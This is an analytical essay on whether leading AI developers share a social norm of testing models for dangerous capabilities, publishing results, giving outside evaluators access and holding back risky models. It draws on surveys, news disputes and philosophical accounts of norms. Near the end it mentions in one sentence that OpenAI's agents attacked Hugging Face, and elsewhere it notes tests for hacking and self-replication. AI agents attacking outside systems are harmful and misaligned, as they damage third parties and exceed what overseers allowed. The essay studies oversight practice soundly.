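The five leading American developers all report testing their models for dangerous abilities, but their reports don't show why they do it. To find out whether testing is a norm among developers, we need to know what they think of it and expect of one another, but there is far less evidence about this than about what they publish.

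### What experts thought in 2023

The best direct evidence of attitudes is old. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from the spring of 2023, before any company had made its pledges to the White House. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied. About half worked for AI companies, and most of the others for universities, think tanks or nonprofits. They rated 50 statements about what the leading companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the statements closest to four of the five rules.

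| The leading companies should... | Closest rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities | Internal tests | 1.9 |
| commission third-party audits of their models | Outside access | 1.8 |
| pause development if they detect dangerous capabilities | Holding back | 1.6 |
| treat internal deployments much like external ones | Internal use | 1.0 |

Probably all but one of the respondents (98%) agreed with the statements about dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. Respondents also thought that companies should publish their plans for making models safe (1.5), which is different from publishing test results. Company staff were less supportive of pausing than the other respondents (1.4 versus 1.9), but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

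Only 55% of those invited replied, but the response rate matters less than the choice of experts. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply would have disagreed with a statement that 50 respondents agreed with, the 50 would still be 54% of those invited. The researchers looked for people with a record in AI safety and governance, and admit they probably favoured people they knew. This matters because a company's safety researchers may think testing is obligatory while its executives think of it as a cost.

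The statements were also abstract, which the researchers suspect increased agreement. Someone can want companies to commission audits without having a view on how much time the auditors should get. People may also say a company should do something when they mean only that it would be wise, and they wouldn't blame a company that didn't.

Support for outside audits seems to have come before the practice. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues found that OpenAI had announced plans to commission such audits, but found no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. So for a short time, nearly all these experts may have approved of a rule requiring outside audits while few companies followed it. By the account in *Explaining Norms*, the rule could already have been a norm among the experts if enough of them knew that the others approved. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether they knew this,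 but the experts may have learned it from the published survey, much as the husbands in Riyadh learned of each other's views from the true figures.

No later survey seems to have asked developers' staff these questions, so more recent evidence comes mainly from public statements. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* to call for compulsory testing by qualified third parties. He also wanted a government agency to be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks.

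Chinese developers have made similar promises. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release. Five more companies signed an updated version in 2025. Zhang and colleagues also mention a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results. If so, DeepSeek may accept the rule about internal tests but not the one about publication.

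Many people outside the companies want more third-party testing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous third-party assessment. The paper's contributors come from 27 organisations, including universities, think tanks and evaluators such as METR, but no leading developers. These people may well have a norm about what developers should do, but that doesn't show that developers share it.

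### Complaints about missing reports

If developers have a norm of publishing test results, we would expect them to object when one of them doesn't publish its results. They had occasion to object to two releases in 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until the following month. It told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish a report when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the pledge it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. It denied breaking the rule but did not dispute the rule itself. The signatories were politicians, though, so their letter doesn't show what other developers thought.

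When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, staff at rival companies objected. TechCrunch reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. He said he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission reckless and a break with what other major developers did, though he conceded that those developers' practices also had problems. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and xAI published a report in August.

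A competitor's employees have an obvious reason to criticise xAI, and these two were speaking for themselves. But their criticism would have made little sense to readers who didn't think developers owed anyone a report. In their replies, neither Google nor xAI's adviser claimed that a developer may release a powerful model and say nothing about its safety, which also suggests that developers were expected to report. As with governments that plead self-defence, the replies are better evidence of what the companies believed others expected than of what they thought themselves.

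On 12 September 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to its systems to check whether the company followed its own safety measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that this was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) reproduces both posts.

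OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research gets a team of six inside the company for four months, and Transluce gets six weeks. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, which is less than it proposed. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

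Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said that the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors had to negotiate over access that Altman had already promised in public. Like some critics of scientists who withhold data, these researchers object at least partly to a broken promise. Someone could agree with them without thinking that a company must let evaluators in if it has promised nothing. The researchers may also hold a grudge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Joint Commitment it had signed at the White House, and wrote that norms for such assessments "have yet to be standardized".

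Anthropic's version of the pledge ran into difficulties too. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports. Both companies apparently agree that outsiders should have access, but there is not yet agreement on what that access should involve.

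### Would developers do it if their rivals didn't?

For Bicchieri, the main question is whether developers prefer to conform on condition that enough others conform and expect them to do the same. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it made that commitment explicitly conditional on having a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

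This differs slightly from the condition in Bicchieri's definition. Suppose a pause would take eight weeks. If Anthropic's nearest rival were twelve weeks behind, Anthropic could pause and still be ahead afterwards, even if nobody else paused. If the rival were two weeks behind, Anthropic would lose its lead unless the rival paused too. If a company would pause in this second case as long as its rival did, and others' expectations also mattered to it, it would be a conditional follower. But we can't tell from the condition about a lead whether Anthropic would pause if its rival did. The condition also concerns pausing development, which goes further than declining to release a model that has failed its tests.

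OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from promises to pause. Each may have relaxed its promise because the others had. But fierce competition could have led all four to do so even if none of them cared what the others had promised.

The pledges about evaluators look more like the result of conditional preferences. Anthropic made its pledge before it knew what OpenAI would do, so that pledge apparently didn't depend on OpenAI's. Altman made his only after Amodei did, as we would expect of a conditional follower. But he may have found the idea persuasive, or may not have wanted OpenAI to look less careful than its main rival. He also said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so he may already have had something similar in mind.

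A retreat by one company would be more revealing. If Anthropic narrowed its evaluators' access and OpenAI then did the same without a new reason of its own, we could be more confident that OpenAI's preference was conditional. The November agreements don't show this, because OpenAI may have narrowed its offer to protect its secrets, regardless of what Anthropic did.

### The talks on a shared standards body

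Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to set standards for one another. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The essay prompted talks among the three companies, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Amodei's September pledge. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

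Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes plans for it to set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Nobody has yet said how it would enforce the standards.

A developer that tests only if its rivals do would have good reason to want such a body, because it would give some assurance that they were testing. But a developer that would test anyway might also want one, to make its rivals more careful. The talks therefore suggest that the three companies care what the others do, but don't show that their own conduct depends on it.

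The body may also cover only a few developers at first. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, summarises reporting by The Information that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round of assessments. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still have a norm among themselves. On Gilbert's view, they could create one by jointly committing to the standards, but discussing a commitment would not be enough.

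For Dietrich and Spiekermann, it matters what the companies say they want required of everyone. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators into their development process. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has called for American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. In Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey, having one company scrutinize another was among the least popular ideas, with an average score of 0.7, though company staff gave it 1.2.

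Calling for a law communicates that one wants an obligation, but perhaps only a legal one. People who campaign for a law against littering usually think that nobody should litter in the meantime. But a developer might want a law on testing because it thinks it shouldn't have to pay for testing until its rivals do. Its support for the law would then be evidence against an informal norm already being in force.

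### Strategy or pressure?

A more sceptical explanation is that developers promote these rules to gain an advantage. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Amodei's plan included a request for an antitrust waiver so that the companies could coordinate. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports his warning that this could look like "moat digging", meaning that the leading companies would protect themselves from competitors. It also reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks companies have enough incentive to move at a safe pace without coordinating.

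The standards body's first assessments leave out Meta and many open-model developers, which suggests that its main purpose is not to burden competitors. But the founders could write the rules now and apply them to others later, and some people in the industry fear that open-model developers would have little say in them. The founders may also want to reassure investors, since they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations before possible stock market listings, according to Reuters.

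Government pressure is probably another motive. The White House reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards before it would get more involved. In November 2026, Australia announced plans to make independent evaluation compulsory for the most advanced models (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). But the companies had first wanted federal oversight, and they continued after the plan for it stalled in Washington. Fear of an American regulator therefore can't fully explain their behavior, although they may expect a future government to be stricter.

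Whether strategic motives rule out a norm depends on the account. If executives think testing is merely good for business, they lack the attitudes that *Explaining Norms* requires, however often they praise testing. Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition could still be met, because it doesn't require sincerity. Bicchieri's account doesn't require endorsement, so a developer that tests because it expects its rivals to test, and to criticise it if it doesn't, could be a conditional follower. A developer that tests only to prevent a new law is not a conditional follower, because its conduct depends on the government's plans and not on what other developers do or think.

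### When nothing visibly goes wrong

Even a rule that developers sincerely accept can gradually come to require less. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was dangerous, whereas earlier they would have expected others to prove it was safe.

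Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are open to the same kind of drift. They describe four mechanisms, drawing on *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes:

- *Production pressure*: competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who want to delay a release have to justify the delay.
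- *False assurance*: people treat the lack of a disaster so far as evidence that the product and the tests are good enough.
- *Structural secrecy*: what safety teams know doesn't reach the people who decide, because the organisation divides their work.
- *Weak outside oversight*: companies write, run and enforce their own tests, much as Boeing employees did a good deal of the safety work that American regulators were supposed to oversee.

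Ten uneventful releases are only weak evidence that the risk of disaster is low. If each release had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a disaster, the probability that all ten would go well would be about 82% (0.98^10). If the chance were 1 in 1,000, it would be about 99%. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely should therefore be only about 55% confident that the risk is the lower one after ten uneventful releases. Most executives would probably find ten such releases much more reassuring than that.

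Barkett and colleagues stress that people can drift in this way while following every procedure, which matters for deciding what developers' norm requires. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, got four days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although OpenAI had agreed to five. A voluntary standard among evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. If nothing visibly goes wrong, four days may come to seem normal. Developers would still endorse outside testing and conform to the rule as they understood it, but the rule would require less than the one experts supported in 2023.

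The historical comparison has limits. Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters, which they acknowledge show how the drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Many organisations may have relaxed their procedures without harm, or tightened them again in time. AI developers also evidently don't treat every warning as normal. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders more access, and OpenAI later shelved a model that had done badly in internal tests. Drift is more likely where a lapse, such as publishing a report a month late, causes no visible harm.

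### Developers who would test whatever others did

On Bicchieri's account, developers that would test their models even if all their rivals stopped have a moral rule or a habit, not a social norm. We can't tell from five safety reports how many developers are like this, but the number affects what happens when one stops testing. Suppose that two of the five would test whatever the others did, and that each of the remaining three would test as long as at least three of the other four did. If one of these three stops, the other two still see three companies testing, so they carry on. If a second one stops, the last sees only two and stops as well. With so few companies, two decisions to stop could reduce the number testing from five to two.

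In *Explaining Norms*, whether a norm is social depends instead on the grounds for people's attitudes. A developer that thinks it must test because an untested model might help someone make a biological weapon has a moral ground, which would be equally good if nobody else tested. Marks's criticism of xAI, however, appealed partly to what other major developers do. To the extent that people in the industry judge one another in this way, the norm is social in the book's sense.

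Developers may therefore have a moral norm of testing and a social norm about how to report the results. The danger of a weapon is a reason to test whether a model could help someone build one, even if no other developer does. But it isn't enough to show whether a company should publish a long technical report on the day of release. Developers' views on that probably depend largely on what other developers publish.

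A company can have moral reasons for making its conduct depend on what others do, though. Anthropic might decline to pause when it has no lead over its rivals because it thinks that its pause would only let a less careful company take over. Its concern about harm would then be the same with or without a lead, but pausing would do less good without one. So its revised policy isn't evidence that it treats holding back as merely a social norm. To tell whether it does, we would need to know whether it would feel bound to pause if its rivals paused and criticised it for carrying on, even if its own pause would make nobody safer.

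### What each account implies

We reached the verdicts in the table by applying the philosophers' accounts ourselves. We took the five leading American developers as the population. If we added the other four companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, it would be doubtful whether publication was a general practice, which Hart requires.

| Rule | Hart: practice and acceptance | *Explaining Norms*: shared attitudes | Bicchieri: conditional preferences | Dietrich and Spiekermann: communication | Missing evidence |
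|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Probably a norm | Probably a norm | Unclear | Probably a norm | Whether any developer would stop if its rivals did |
| Publication | Probably a norm | Probably a norm | Unclear | Probably a norm | When reports appear, and whether executives think they owe them |
| Outside access | Possibly, for some access | Probably, for some access | Possibly a norm | Probably, for some access | What OpenAI would have offered without Anthropic's pledge |
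| Internal use | Unclear | Doubtful | Unclear | Doubtful | How often developers test before internal use, and what their staff now think of the rule |
| Holding back | Unclear | Possibly a norm | Unclear | Doubtful | How many models have failed, and whether developers would hold theirs back if rivals did |

The verdicts on outside access are limited to "some access" because developers have agreed on little else. OpenAI's safety framework promises outside tests of safeguards only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" them, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI reserves this choice for itself, so it doesn't seem to think it owes outsiders access to every model.

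The case that holding back is a norm is weaker on communication than on attitudes, because four of the five companies have publicly weakened their promises to pause. Their executives may still think it wrong to release a dangerous model, but they have made it less clear to one another that they want holding back to be obligatory. Valentini would probably also doubt that it is a norm, since an intention that a company gives up when competition increases is hardly robust.
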